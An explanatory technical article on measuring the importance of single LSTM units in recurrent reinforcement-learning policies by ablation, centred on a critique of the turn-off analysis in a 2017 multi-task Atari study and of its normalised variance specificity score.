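# Turning off single units to measure their importance in recurrent reinforcement-learning policies

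## Recurrent policies and what happens when a unit is turned off

Turning off a hidden unit measures how much a trained neural network depends on it. A hidden unit outputs a single number at each time step. The experimenter holds that number at zero, leaves the weights unchanged and records how much performance changes. Researchers call this ablation or lesioning. In reinforcement learning, the network is often a recurrent policy, which has memory and chooses an agent's actions, and performance is the agent's score on each task it has learned. Repeating the measurement for every unit and every task gives the turnoff analysis, which Sharma, Hegde and colleagues (2017) applied to Atari-playing agents in *Learning to Multi-Task by Active Sampling*.

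### Agents, scores and memory

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a game screen, and takes an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new observation. The policy is the rule that turns the observations so far into an action, or into a probability for each available action. Many tasks come in episodes, which stop at a terminal state such as the end of a game. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the agent typically resets its internal state when a new episode begins. The score is the total reward or game points of one episode. Because the game and the policy's choice of actions both involve chance, an experimenter averages the score over several episodes. The intact score is this average when every unit is working.

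One network can learn several tasks, which in Murphy's usage can differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards, as two video games do. Sharma and colleagues trained single networks on sets of 6 to 21 Atari games. All the games shared one output layer with 18 actions, and the network received no label for the game in progress, so it could identify the game only from the screen. Such a design doesn't reserve units for particular games, so if some units matter for only one game, that specialization came from training.

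A policy that reads only the current observation often lacks information it needs. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) gives the example of Pong, where one screen shows the ball's position but not its direction, which the paddle's best position depends on. The usual remedy at the time was to feed the network the last four screens, which fails when a task depends on anything older. Hausknecht and Stone gave the network one screen at a time and added a recurrent layer after the image-processing layers. This network still played well when they made Pong harder by blanking each screen with probability one half.

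A recurrent layer carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next and updates it with each observation. The update itself does not have to be trained. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, froze the recurrent weights at their random starting values, trained the layers around them, and got competitive scores on most of their tasks, including ones that required recall over hundreds of steps. So when turning off a unit lowers the score, the unit may have mattered only because the output layer was trained to use a signal that random weights happened to produce.

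### One unit of an LSTM

The recurrent layer in much of this work is a long short-term memory, or LSTM. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) placed 256 LSTM units after the last hidden layer of an Atari agent, and Sharma and colleagues reused the design. Their LSTM feeds two output layers. One produces the action probabilities, and the other produces an estimate of future reward that is used only for training.

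Let $x_t$ be the input from the layers below at step $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ the LSTM's output one step earlier. In the form that Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, list as the variant without peepholes (extra connections that come up again below), the layer computes

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
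$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + R_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The matrices $W$ and $R$ and the vectors $b$ hold the trained weights. $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The cell state $c_t$ is the long-term memory. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the previous cell state stays, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate $g_t$ enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes to the output $h_t$.

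Unit $j$ consists of the $j$-th entry of each of these lists: one cell $c_j$, its three gates, its candidate and its output $h_j$. The cell update works entry by entry, so $c_j$ never directly enters another unit's cell. The output $h_j$ passes through the matrices $R$ and reaches the gates and candidates of every unit in the layer at the next step. Unit $j$ therefore affects the rest of the network only through $h_j$.

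A unit can also store a value for many steps before that value affects its output. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes how a value stays trapped in the cell, without affecting the output, while the gates are closed. Such a unit has an output near zero for long stretches. Forcing the output to exactly zero changes almost nothing during those stretches, but it does damage at the step where the output gate would have opened.

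### How the effect spreads

The output layer computes a number called a logit for each action $a$, as a weighted sum of the LSTM outputs, and turns the logits into probabilities. Silencing unit $j$ from step $t$ onward removes the term $V_{aj}h_{j,t}$ from the logit of action $a$ at step $t$, where $h_{j,t}$ is the unit's output and $V_{aj}$ is the weight from the unit to that action.

In a hypothetical case with two actions, the logits are 1.0 and 0.6, so the agent takes the first action with probability 0.60. One unit has an output of 0.5 and weights of 1.2 and −0.4 to the two actions, so it contributes 0.6 to the first logit and −0.2 to the second. Turning the unit off changes the logits to 0.4 and 0.8, and the probability of the first action falls to 0.40 at that same step. If the two weights were equal, turning the unit off would shift both logits by the same amount and leave the probabilities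 unchanged.

The other units change at step $t+1$, because each gate and candidate in the layer loses the term that $h_{j,t}$ contributed through $R$. Another unit's forget gate may be 0.7 instead of 0.95, for example. That unit then loses more of what it had stored, and restoring unit $j$ later does not bring it back.

Turning off unit $j$ may also change the agent's actions. If the paddle ends up in a different place and misses the ball, for example, the next screens will differ from those the intact agent would have received. Every unit then receives different input, including units with no connection to unit $j$.

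The quantity that an ablation experiment reports is

$$\Delta_j = J_{-j} - J,$$

where $J$ is the intact score and $J_{-j}$ the average score with unit $j$ off. It mixes the direct effect on the action probabilities with the indirect effects through memory and through the environment. A unit with no weight at all to the output layer can still have a large $\Delta_j$, if the other units' gates depend on it. An experimenter who wants to keep the environment out can record the observations from an intact run, feed the same sequence to the ablated network and compare the action probabilities step by step. At the first step any difference is direct; later differences include the route through memory. What the replay cannot give is a score, since the ablated agent never gets to act.

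Treating the agent and its surroundings as one system makes the mixture easier to reason about. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, write the joint state as $(s_t, h_t)$, with $s_t$ for the environment and $h_t$ for the policy's memory. They trained policies on mazes and video games, waited until behaviour had settled into a repeating loop, and then disturbed either $s_t$ or $h_t$. The system briefly left the loop and then returned. Each disturbance changed the state once and left the update rule alone, whereas an ablation that lasts the whole episode changes the rule at every step, so the altered system may not return to the old loop. The result therefore doesn't show that ablations are harmless in general. It is better evidence about short ablations, whose effects could fade after the unit is turned back on.

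### Three ways to turn a unit off

"Setting the unit to zero" can mean at least three operations on an LSTM.

| Operation | Output layer receives | Other units receive | Cell $c_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide $h_j$ from the output layer | 0 | the true $h_j$ | keeps updating |
| Hide $h_j$ everywhere | 0 | 0 | keeps updating |
| Zero the cell at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding $h_j$ from only the output layer removes the unit's direct connection to that layer but keeps its connections to the other units. The other units can still change, because the agent acts differently and so receives different observations. Hiding $h_j$ everywhere also removes the unit's recurrent connections, so comparing the two scores shows how much performance depends on those connections. Sharma and colleagues describe forcing a neuron "in LSTM output to 0", which could mean either operation.

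Over a whole episode, hiding $h_j$ everywhere has the same effect on the rest of the network as zeroing the cell, even though the cell accumulates content in the first case and stays empty in the second. Suppose one run uses each operation, and both start from the reset state with the same random draws. At the first step, the observation and everything carried over are the same in both runs, so all the gates take the same values and all the other units produce the same outputs. Unit $j$ outputs zero in both runs, in one because the experimenter masks it and in the other because $\tanh(0)=0$. The action probabilities are therefore the same, the agents take the same action, and the environment returns the same next observation. The second step starts from the same state except for the content of $c_j$, which nothing outside unit $j$ can read. The same argument applies to every later step, so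 the two operations give the same expected score.

Hiding a unit's output and zeroing its cell have different effects if the experimenter releases the unit midway, for instance to find out at which stage of a game it matters. Say that the cell of a unit whose output was hidden has built up to 2.0 by the time of release, and that at the next step the forget gate is 0.95, the new input adds 0.1 and the output gate is 0.8. The cell becomes $0.95 \times 2.0 + 0.1 = 2.0$, and the output is $0.8 \times \tanh(2.0) \approx 0.77$. If the cell had been zeroed instead, it would hold only the new 0.1, and the output would be about 0.08. With the gates fixed at these values, the gap between the two cells takes 13 or 14 steps to halve. So hiding a unit's output for part of an episode tests whether the network needed its signal during that stretch, while zeroing the cell also erases whatever the unit had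 stored for later.

Peepholes, which are connections from a cell to the gates, do not break the equivalence in the standard form that Greff and colleagues describe. Each unit has one peephole weight per gate, and that weight reaches only the unit's own gates, so the content of a hidden cell can alter only its own future content and an unused output. The equivalence would fail if one unit's cell fed another unit's gates. Many networks have no peepholes. *RUDDER* (2018) cites a large comparison of LSTM variants in which removing them did not hurt performance.

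Some other architectures do not present this choice in the same form. The gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM that Wang and colleagues also used, has no separate cell. It outputs the same number that it carries forward, so a single overwrite changes both.

Another variant removes only a unit's memory. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban using a convolutional LSTM. The network's state is made up of channels, each a grid of values laid over the board. They set a channel's carried-over value to zero and let the network recompute its activation from recent input and the other channels. The channel could still respond to the board but could no longer hold a plan over many steps. Doing this to the 59 channels they had identified as storing planned paths cut the share of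 puzzles solved by 57.6%, against 10.5% for the other 37. Random sets of 37 path channels still gave a drop of 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the gap. Holding the whole output at zero would have removed both memory and immediate response, making it impossible to separate their effects.

Researchers can turn off a unit by fixing it at zero or at another value. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), for example, held an LSTM's states at their average values.

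### The lesion analogy

The reasoning comes from the study of brain damage. If an animal loses a piece of tissue and then fails at something it could do before, the intact animal needed that tissue, or something that depended on it. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) splits the neurons in a robot's control network into ten groups and zeroes the weights of each group in turn, which it likens to removing small groups of neurons from the motor cortex one after another. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that silencing a single neuron is technically difficult in a brain, while in an artificial network an experimenter can do it exactly and observe every other unit's response. Even so, a drop in score shows that this network, with these weights, needed the unit on this task, but not what the unit computes.

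In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) silenced each of 1,300 LSTM units in turn and tested whether the network still ranked the correct verb form above the wrong one. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy" fell from 92% to 48%, about chance. The network therefore needed this unit when the subject was plural, but the drop does not establish that the unit stores the subject's number. A unit that only kept other cells from losing the number could have produced the same drop. As evidence of storage, Lakretz and colleagues followed the unit's gates through the sentence and found that the cell held its value across the intervening noun. They also found that the unit's output weights separated singular from plural verbs.

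Turning off a unit measures its importance only to "this network", which also distinguishes it from another experiment called ablation. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) replaced the whole LSTM layer with an ordinary layer of the same number of units and trained new agents from the start. Those agents still learned to perform better than a single sample of evidence would allow, but decision information appeared in their units only on the last step before a response, whereas it built up gradually in the recurrent agents. The new agents could learn another method during training, but a network that loses a unit after training cannot, so its score may drop sharply even if the task can be learned without that unit.

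## The Atari study that introduced the turn-off analysis

Sharma and colleagues introduced the turn-off analysis to explain a large difference in scores between agents trained on the same Atari games with the same network design. The agents that practised more often on their weak games scored higher than the one that picked games uniformly at random. Sharma's team suggested that the better agents had learned features that help in many games, and turned off LSTM units one at a time to test this. The work appeared as a preprint in 2017 and at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2018.

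The wider aim was to train one network on many games without first training a separate expert for each. Earlier methods trained the experts and then had a single student network imitate them, which takes a lot of data and computing. *Online Multi-Task Learning Using Active Sampling* (Sharma and Ravindran, 2017) had already proposed training without experts. The follow-up with Jha and Hegde compared several rules for choosing which game the network should train on next.

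### How each agent chose its next game

Every agent learned with A3C, a method in which parallel copies of an agent play and update one shared network. The screen passes through three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 256 units each before it reaches the 256-unit LSTM and the shared 18-action output. The network receives no label for the game. At the end of each episode, the training procedure picks the next game.

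BA3C, the baseline agent, gives every game the same probability. The other agents need a target score $T_i$ for each game $i$, which Sharma and colleagues took from published single-game agents. If $a_i$ is the agent's recent score on game $i$, its shortfall is

$$m_i = \frac{T_i - a_i}{T_i}.$$

A5C averages the last ten training episodes of each game to get $a_i$ and converts the shortfalls directly into probabilities:

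$$p_i = \frac{e^{m_i/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{m_l/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the rule favours weak games, and tuning gave a value of 0.05. At that value, if the agent reaches 90% of the target on one game and 50% on another, the weaker game is about 3,000 times as likely to come next ($e^{(0.5-0.1)/0.05} = e^8$).

UA4C treats the choice of game as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler working out which of several slot machines pays best. The reward for picking a game is how far the agent falls short of its target score on it, plus a bonus if the game is rarely picked. EA4C trains a second recurrent network to choose the games. This network is rewarded for picking games the agent is weak at and for raising the agent's three lowest scores relative to target.

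### The scores to be explained

The authors tuned all their settings on a set of six games: Space Invaders, Seaquest, Crazy Climber, Demon Attack, Name This Game and Star Gunner. Each agent trained on this set for 300 million steps, half of what six single-game agents would have used in total. The main performance measure, for $k$ games, is

$$q_{am} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\min\left(\frac{a_i}{T_i},\,1\right).$$

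An agent that reaches every target gets 1. The cap stops one very high score from hiding failures in other games. On the eight-game set, BA3C's average without the cap was 132, far above the other agents' averages, because it had trained a great deal on Enduro, where the target was only 0.77 points. With the cap, its average was 0.295.

| Game set | Games | A5C | UA4C | EA4C | BA3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
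| MT1 | 6 | 0.799 | 0.779 | 0.779 | 0.316 |
| MT2 | 6 | 0.601 | 0.506 | 0.585 | 0.398 |
| MT3 | 6 | 0.646 | 0.685 | 0.591 | 0.337 |
| MT4 | 8 | 0.915 | 0.938 | 0.963 | 0.295 |
| MT5 | 12 | 0.650 | 0.673 | 0.587 | 0.260 |
| MT6 | 12 | 0.741 | 0.756 | 0.730 | 0.286 |
| MT7 | 21 | 0.607 | 0.375 | 0.648 | 0.308 |

Sharma and colleagues say the active samplers scored more than twice as high as the baseline, BA3C. This is true of all three samplers on MT1, MT4, MT5 and MT6, but not of UA4C on the 21-game set. There, UA4C barely beat BA3C, even though the network had about twice as many weights as on the smaller sets.

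All the games share one output layer with the same 18 actions, but this sharing does not explain the gap between the uniform-sampling baseline and A5C. When each game had its own output layer, the uniform sampler scored 0.244 on MT1, lower than with the shared layer, and A5C scored 0.771.

### From scores to a heat map

The turn-off analysis takes a trained agent and runs as follows.

1. Hold the output of one LSTM unit at zero and let the agent play every game.
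2. Compare each score with the intact score and take the absolute percentage change. With $J_i$ for the intact score on game $i$ and $J_{i,-j}$ for the score with unit $j$ off, this is $D_{ij} = 100\,|J_{i,-j} - J_i| / J_i$.
3. Do the same for every other unit.
4. Normalise the changes separately for each unit. The result is the turn-off matrix $A$, with one row per game and one column per unit.
5. Compute the variance of each column, which is the unit's task-specificity score.
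6. Sort the columns from lowest variance to highest and draw the matrix as a heat map.

Suppose, for illustration, that normalising means dividing each column by its sum. A unit whose removal changes all six scores by 10% gets six entries of 1/6, with a variance of 0. A unit whose removal changes only the Seaquest score, by 60%, gets one entry of 1 and five of 0, with a variance of 5/36, or about 0.14. The first unit appears at the left of the map in a single colour, and the second appears at the right with one cell that stands out.

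Sharma and colleagues call a unit task-agnostic if it is about equally responsible for performance on many of the tasks. They compare their maps by eye, pointing to "how uniformly pink" UA4C's map is beside BA3C's, and conclude that the active samplers learned many more task-agnostic features than the baseline. They don't report the number of task-agnostic units or the average variance for any agent, so readers cannot tell how large the difference is. The preprint's conclusion also mentioned "some task-specific features" in the active samplers, but the conference version omits that phrase, although it describes the procedure in the same way.

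Inferring general features from even columns assumes that features sit in single units. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on two unrelated tasks. Ablating units could not separate the tasks, but ablating subspaces of the joint activity could. A uniformly pink map might therefore come from game-specific features spread over the same units.

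### The firing analysis

A companion experiment measured when units are active, without turning any of them off. Sharma and colleagues ran each agent for ten episodes on each game. They counted a unit as firing at a time step if its output, which lies between −1 and 1 in an LSTM, was at least 0.3 in absolute value. They counted it as firing for a game if it fired in at least 1% of that game's steps. They kept this 1% threshold low because an important unit might detect a rare event. Episodes in the six-game sets lasted around 1,000 steps, so a unit had to fire in only about ten steps per episode to count.

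They ran this on all seven game sets. In the active samplers, a large fraction of units fired much of the time in at least half the games. BA3C had relatively more units that fired in only a few games.

The Atari study presents the turn-off analysis as needing no thresholds, whereas the firing analysis depends on two cut-offs. A unit that is active in 2% of steps in five games and 90% in the sixth counts as firing for all six. A unit whose output never exceeds 0.25 counts as firing for none of them, even if its weights to the output layer are large.

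The firing analysis measures activity rather than importance, a more basic limitation that moving the thresholds would not fix. A unit with a constant output of 0.5 fires in every game, but it only adds a fixed amount to each logit and gate it feeds, and the agent might play just as well without it. Turning the unit off tests this directly. However, the turn-off maps cover only one set of agents, whereas the firing analysis showed the same contrast between samplers in seven. Each of the seven was newly trained on its own set of games, though many games recur across sets.

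### Details missing from the published procedure

Neither version of the paper gives enough detail to repeat the turn-off analysis exactly. The most important gap is the normalisation in step 4. The phrase "normalized for each neuron" could mean dividing each column by its sum, dividing it by its largest entry, or rescaling it to run from 0 to 1, and these methods can rank the same units differently. It cannot mean dividing each column by its standard deviation, because every column would then have a variance of 1 and sorting by variance could not rank the units.

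The paper also doesn't report the number of episodes per ablated unit. The firing analysis used ten episodes per game, and the routine evaluations during training used five. One agent with 256 units and six games needs 1,536 average scores, so even five episodes each would mean 7,680 episodes. Using fewer would save computation, but chance differences between episodes would then have more influence on the matrix, where they look like effects of ablation.

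It is also unclear from the paper whether the other LSTM units receive the zero, and Sharma and colleagues don't name the game set used for the maps. It was probably MT1, because the set had six games and the firing analysis printed beside the maps used MT1.

The variances in BA3C's map come from five numbers, while the other agents' come from six. The caption explains that BA3C scored 0 on one game, so its columns were normalised over the other five. Leaving that game out was hard to avoid, because a percentage change from zero is undefined.

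The zero is also hard to reconcile with the paper's score tables. Alongside $q_{am}$, the paper reports a geometric mean of the same capped ratios, which would be exactly 0 if any game had a score of 0. For BA3C it is positive on all three six-game sets, and on MT1 it is 0.151. The harmonic mean on MT1 is 0.060, so the six values of $\max(T_i/a_i, 1)$ add up to 6/0.060 = 100. Each is at least 1, so none can exceed 95, and every score must have been at least 1/95 of its target, or about 1%. The turn-off analysis must therefore have used different episodes or a different saved copy of the agent. If only the episodes differed, chance alone made the intact agent's score on that game zero in one set and positive in the other.

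The study also does not report whether the maps look the same when training is repeated from new random weights. Training runs with the same recipe can produce networks that divide the work differently. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Pong agents whose image-processing layers stayed at random values ended up with 5, 7 or 11 active units in the next layer, depending on the run. With trainable image layers, the count was about 64 each time. With only one network per sampling method, a difference between two maps could come from either the sampling or the starting weights.

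### Whether shared features caused the higher scores

Sharma and colleagues claim that their agents perform so well because of task-agnostic features. The alternative they consider is that a large network learns separate features for each game. The maps are relevant to which of these is true, but four agents are too few to support the causal claim. Three of them scored between 0.779 and 0.799 on MT1 and the fourth scored 0.316, so the comparison is between three good agents and one bad one. Among the three, UA4C has the map that Sharma and colleagues single out as even, but A5C scored slightly higher than UA4C.

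Part of the association follows from the definition. A unit can be equally responsible for performance on six games only if the agent plays all six reasonably well, and BA3C had learned almost nothing in at least one of them. Low intact scores alone can also make a column uneven. A chance difference of 100 points is a 1% change if the intact score is 10,000 but a 50% change if it is 200. An agent that plays some games well and others badly would then seem to have task-specific units, whatever its units compute. On this reading, the poor scores produce the uneven map, which is the reverse of the paper's explanation.

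The sampling rule might also cause both things separately. More practice on weak games raises their scores and gives them more influence over the weights of every unit. In the conference version, Sharma and colleagues argue that active sampling prevents forgetting. If training on one game damages performance on another, the shortfall on that second game grows and the agent soon practises it again. This account of the high scores doesn't need general features, because the process would work just as well in a network with separate units for each game.

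UA4C's result on the 21-game set also fits the claim poorly. The authors say that all their active samplers have many units that fire across at least half the games, and they make no exception for this set, yet UA4C scored 0.375 there against the baseline's 0.308. This suggests that broadly active units are not enough for good play, but it isn't decisive because the authors give no unit counts for individual sets.

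More recent work on a different kind of network found something similar. Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, looked for the weights that a trained network needs for each of several related navigation tasks. For each task, they learned a mask that switched off as many weights as possible while preserving the network's estimates of future reward. Of the weights that at least one task needed, every task needed about 97% in a simple grid world and 98% in an underwater simulator. The underwater agent had learned a mediocre policy, with similar performance on every task, which shows that extensive sharing can accompany poor performance. The tasks were much more alike than six Atari games, and the network received a label for the current task, so the percentages are weak evidence about Atari agents.

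Testing the causal claim would require changing how general the features are while keeping the sampling rule fixed. As future work, the study suggests an extra training penalty that could do this by pushing each unit towards the same average firing rate in every game. If adding this penalty to BA3C raised its scores towards those of A5C, general features would be a plausible cause. If the units became more even but the scores stayed low, they would not. An easier step would be to compare maps from agents with intermediate scores. The study includes some on MT1, such as a version of UA4C that estimates its own targets by doubling them whenever it reaches them, which scored 0.661, and one with human scores as targets, which scored 0.616.

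### Later use of the method

No later study appears to have built the same tasks-by-units matrix, but *L-SA* (2023) used A5C's sampling rule as a baseline for an agent learning to reach two normal and two hard targets. The success rate was 56.4 ± 17.6% with A5C's rule and 49.6 ± 7.1% with uniform sampling. This advantage is much smaller than in the Atari study and well within the spread of the results.

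Other studies have ablated units in different ways. *How Do You Act?* (2020) turned off groups of units in agents that swing up or balance a pole. In language models, *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (2024) identified neurons as specific to a task, then set them to zero to test whether the task depended on them.

The most similar modern study is *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), which examines models that process images and text. It covers four tasks, including answering questions about a picture and reading the text in it. It ranks neurons by their estimated causal effect on each task, keeps the top 1% for each, and groups them by the tasks they are critical to. Most of these neurons were critical to only one task. Among the groups shared between tasks, ablating the neurons common to all four did less damage than ablating some groups common to fewer. Keeping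 only the top-ranked neurons excludes those that hardly matter to any task, whereas the 2017 procedure gives every unit a column in the map.

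## What the normalised matrix keeps and what it discards

Every unit's column in the turn-off matrix has the same total, even if the unit hardly affects any game. The column shows how the unit's effects divide among the games, but not how large they were or whether turning the unit off raised or lowered the scores.

### From scores to a column

Write $s_i$ for the intact score on task $i$ and $s_{ij}$ for the average score with unit $j$ off. The proportional change is

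$$d_{ij} = \frac{|s_{ij} - s_i|}{|s_i|},$$

and with $k$ tasks the matrix entry is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{d_{ij}}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} d_{lj}}.$$

Sharma and colleagues don't specify how they normalised the matrix. The natural reading is that they divided each column by its sum, and their use of the matrix supports this. If they had rescaled each column to run from 0 to 1, every column would contain both ends of the colour scale, and no map could look uniformly pink. If they had divided each column by its largest entry, the variance would be a poor measure of specificity, as explained below.

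The entries add up to 1, so their mean is always $1/k$, and the column's variance, the task-specificity score, is

$$v_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{1}{k}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} A_{ij}^2 - \frac{1}{k^2}.$$

Some software divides by $k-1$ instead of $k$ when it computes a variance. That multiplies every score in a map by the same factor, so the order of the columns stays the same.

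### Four units, two columns

Suppose an agent plays three games with intact scores of 1000, 200 and 50, and an experimenter turns off four units in turn.

| Unit | Scores with the unit off | Proportional changes | Column of $A$ | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500, 100, 25 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 990, 198, 49.5 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1500, 200, 50 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2/9 |
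| 4 | 500, 200, 50 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 2/9 |

Units 1 and 2 have identical columns in the normalised matrix, even though turning off unit 1 halves the agent's score in every game and turning off unit 2 lowers it by only 1%, too little for anyone watching the agent play to notice.

Units 3 and 4 also have identical columns, although the agent needs unit 4 for the first game and plays that game better without unit 3. Someone trying to improve the agent would remove unit 3 and keep unit 4, but the map doesn't show which is which.

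Opposite effects can also occur within one column. Suppose turning off a fifth unit raises the first score to 1200 and cuts the other two to 160 and 40. Each score changes by 20%, so the column's entries are equal and their variance is 0. The unit hurts performance in the first game and helps in the other two, yet it would appear at the far left of the map, among the most task-agnostic units.

The discarded information takes up little space. Let $c_j$ be the sum of the changes in column $j$ before normalisation. Then

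$$s_{ij} = s_i \pm A_{ij}\,c_j\,|s_i|,$$

so anyone who has the matrix can recover every score from the column totals, the signs and the intact scores. For 256 units and six games, that means 256 totals, 1,536 signs and six intact scores.

If turning off a unit has no effect, its column total is zero and its normalised column is undefined. In practice, chance differences between episodes leave small changes in every column, and dividing by a small total enlarges them. A unit that does nothing can therefore look specialised for whichever game happened to vary most.

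### The largest possible variance

Every entry of a column lies between 0 and 1, so $A_{ij}^2$ is never larger than $A_{ij}$. The squares therefore add up to at most 1, and

$$v_j \le \frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k^2} = \frac{k-1}{k^2}.$$

A column reaches this bound only if one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. The bound is 2/9 for three games, which is the variance of units 3 and 4 above. It is 4/25 (0.160) for five games and 5/36 (0.139) for six. In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin divide a standard deviation by the square root of this bound, so their index runs from 0 to 1.

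The bound matters for the Atari maps because BA3C's map has five games and the others have six. A BA3C unit that affects only one game scores 0.160, while the same kind of unit in another agent scores 0.139. The BA3C score is 15% higher only because its map has fewer games. For a unit that affects three games equally, the score is slightly lower with five games (0.027) than with six (0.028).

On a shared colour scale, an even column would also have a different shade for BA3C than for the others, because each entry would be 1/5 instead of 1/6. Readers can therefore compare the maps by the evenness within each column, but not by overall shade.

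These differences are too small to create a striking contrast between maps. Dividing each variance by its bound would make the most specialised units comparable across maps. Recomputing the other three maps without the game that BA3C failed would make the comparison fairer, but it could hide specialists. If turning off a unit changes that game's score by 60% and the other five by 2% each, its variance is 0.095 on all six games but 0 on the remaining five, so the clearest specialist in the network would appear perfectly task-agnostic. The new maps would be comparable with BA3C's, but only as descriptions of those five games.

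### Dividing by the largest entry

The other common way to normalise a column is to divide by its maximum. Geneticists have compared the two methods on tables of the same shape, with tissues as rows and genes as columns, to find out whether a gene is active in one tissue or in all of them. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi (2016), in *A benchmark of gene expression tissue-specificity metrics*, tested nine measures. One of them, the tissue specificity index, divides by the sum and takes the largest share. Another, called Tau, divides by the maximum. For a unit's changes, Tau would be

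$$\tau_j = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{d_{ij}}{\max_l d_{lj}}\right),$$

which is 0 for an even column and 1 for a column with a single non-zero entry, however many tasks there are.

Dividing by the maximum loses size and sign, just as dividing by the sum does. Units 1 and 2 would both have the column (1, 1, 1), and units 3 and 4 would both have (1, 0, 0). But the variance behaves very differently under the two methods. The table below shows this for a unit that affects some of six games equally and the rest not at all.

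| Games affected | Variance, column divided by sum | Variance, column divided by maximum | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.222 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.250 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.222 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.139 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After division by the maximum, the variance is highest for a unit that affects half the games. A unit that matters in five games gets the same score as a unit that matters in one, so sorting by variance doesn't separate them. Tau or a similar measure is therefore a better choice than the variance after this normalisation.

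After division by the sum, the variance ranks the units in the right order but spaces them unevenly, whereas tau falls in equal steps as the number of games a unit affects increases. A unit that affects two games has only 40% of the maximum variance, and units that affect three to six games all fall in the bottom fifth of the range. A map sorted by variance could therefore show low scores nearly everywhere even if many of its units matter in only half the games.

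In the genetic data, Tau was also the best at identifying genes with known tissue-specific functions, such as sperm production. This is a reason to try it on units, although nobody has an equivalent list of units with known functions in an Atari agent.

Any specificity score also depends on which rows the matrix includes. In the same benchmark, Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi recomputed each measure on 1,000 random sets of five tissues and compared the results with those from all 27. The average correlation was above 0.4 for the more robust measures, including Tau, and below 0.2 for the tissue specificity index. The sets that agreed best with the full data all included the testis, which has the most specific genes. Similarly, a unit that is task-agnostic across six shooting games might look specialised once a maze game is added.

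Weakly expressed genes looked more specific on every measure, with correlations between expression and specificity ranging from −0.69 to −0.93 in one type of data. Part of this may be real biology. In a turn-off matrix, units with small total effects could look specific because their columns are mostly noise. Plotting each unit's specificity against its column total $c_j$ would show whether specificity falls as the total effect rises.

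### Small, zero and negative scores

The proportional change $d_{ij}$ divides by the intact score, which makes sense if zero points means no skill and the agent scores well above zero. Several Atari games violate one or the other of these conditions.

Suppose an agent scores exactly the target of 0.77 in Enduro, a racing game, and turning off a unit raises that score by 10 points but halves the agent's scores in the seven other games in the set. The change is about 1,300% in Enduro and 50% in each of the others, so Enduro accounts for 79% of the column. The unit then looks specialised for Enduro, even though the agent relies heavily on it in the other seven games.

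In Pong, each side gets a point when the other misses, and the game ends when one side reaches 21. The score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, retrained five published agents, one of which averaged −5.5. For that agent, losing one more point is a change of 18%. For an agent at −0.5 it is 200%, and for an agent at 19.5 it is 5%. The percentage goes to infinity as the score approaches zero, even though a score of zero means that the agent is level with the computer opponent, which takes considerable skill. Without the absolute value in the denominator, an agent with a negative score would also have negative entries, and a column's total could be near zero.

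A random player's average score is a better floor than zero because it is roughly what the agent would get if it lost everything it had learned. *Atari-5* (2022) lists random and human scores for the standard Atari games. The table shows the random scores next to the targets from Sharma and colleagues. The random Pong score comes from Lu and colleagues. All five games belong to one of the twelve-game sets in the Atari study.

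| Game | Target score | Random play | Change if all skill is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 560 | 1.72 | −99.7% |
| Atlantis | 163,660 | 12,850 | −92.1% |
| Centipede | 3,300 | 2,090.87 | −36.6% |
| Pong | 19.5 | −20.7 | −206% |
| Bowling | 17 | 23.11 | +35.9% |

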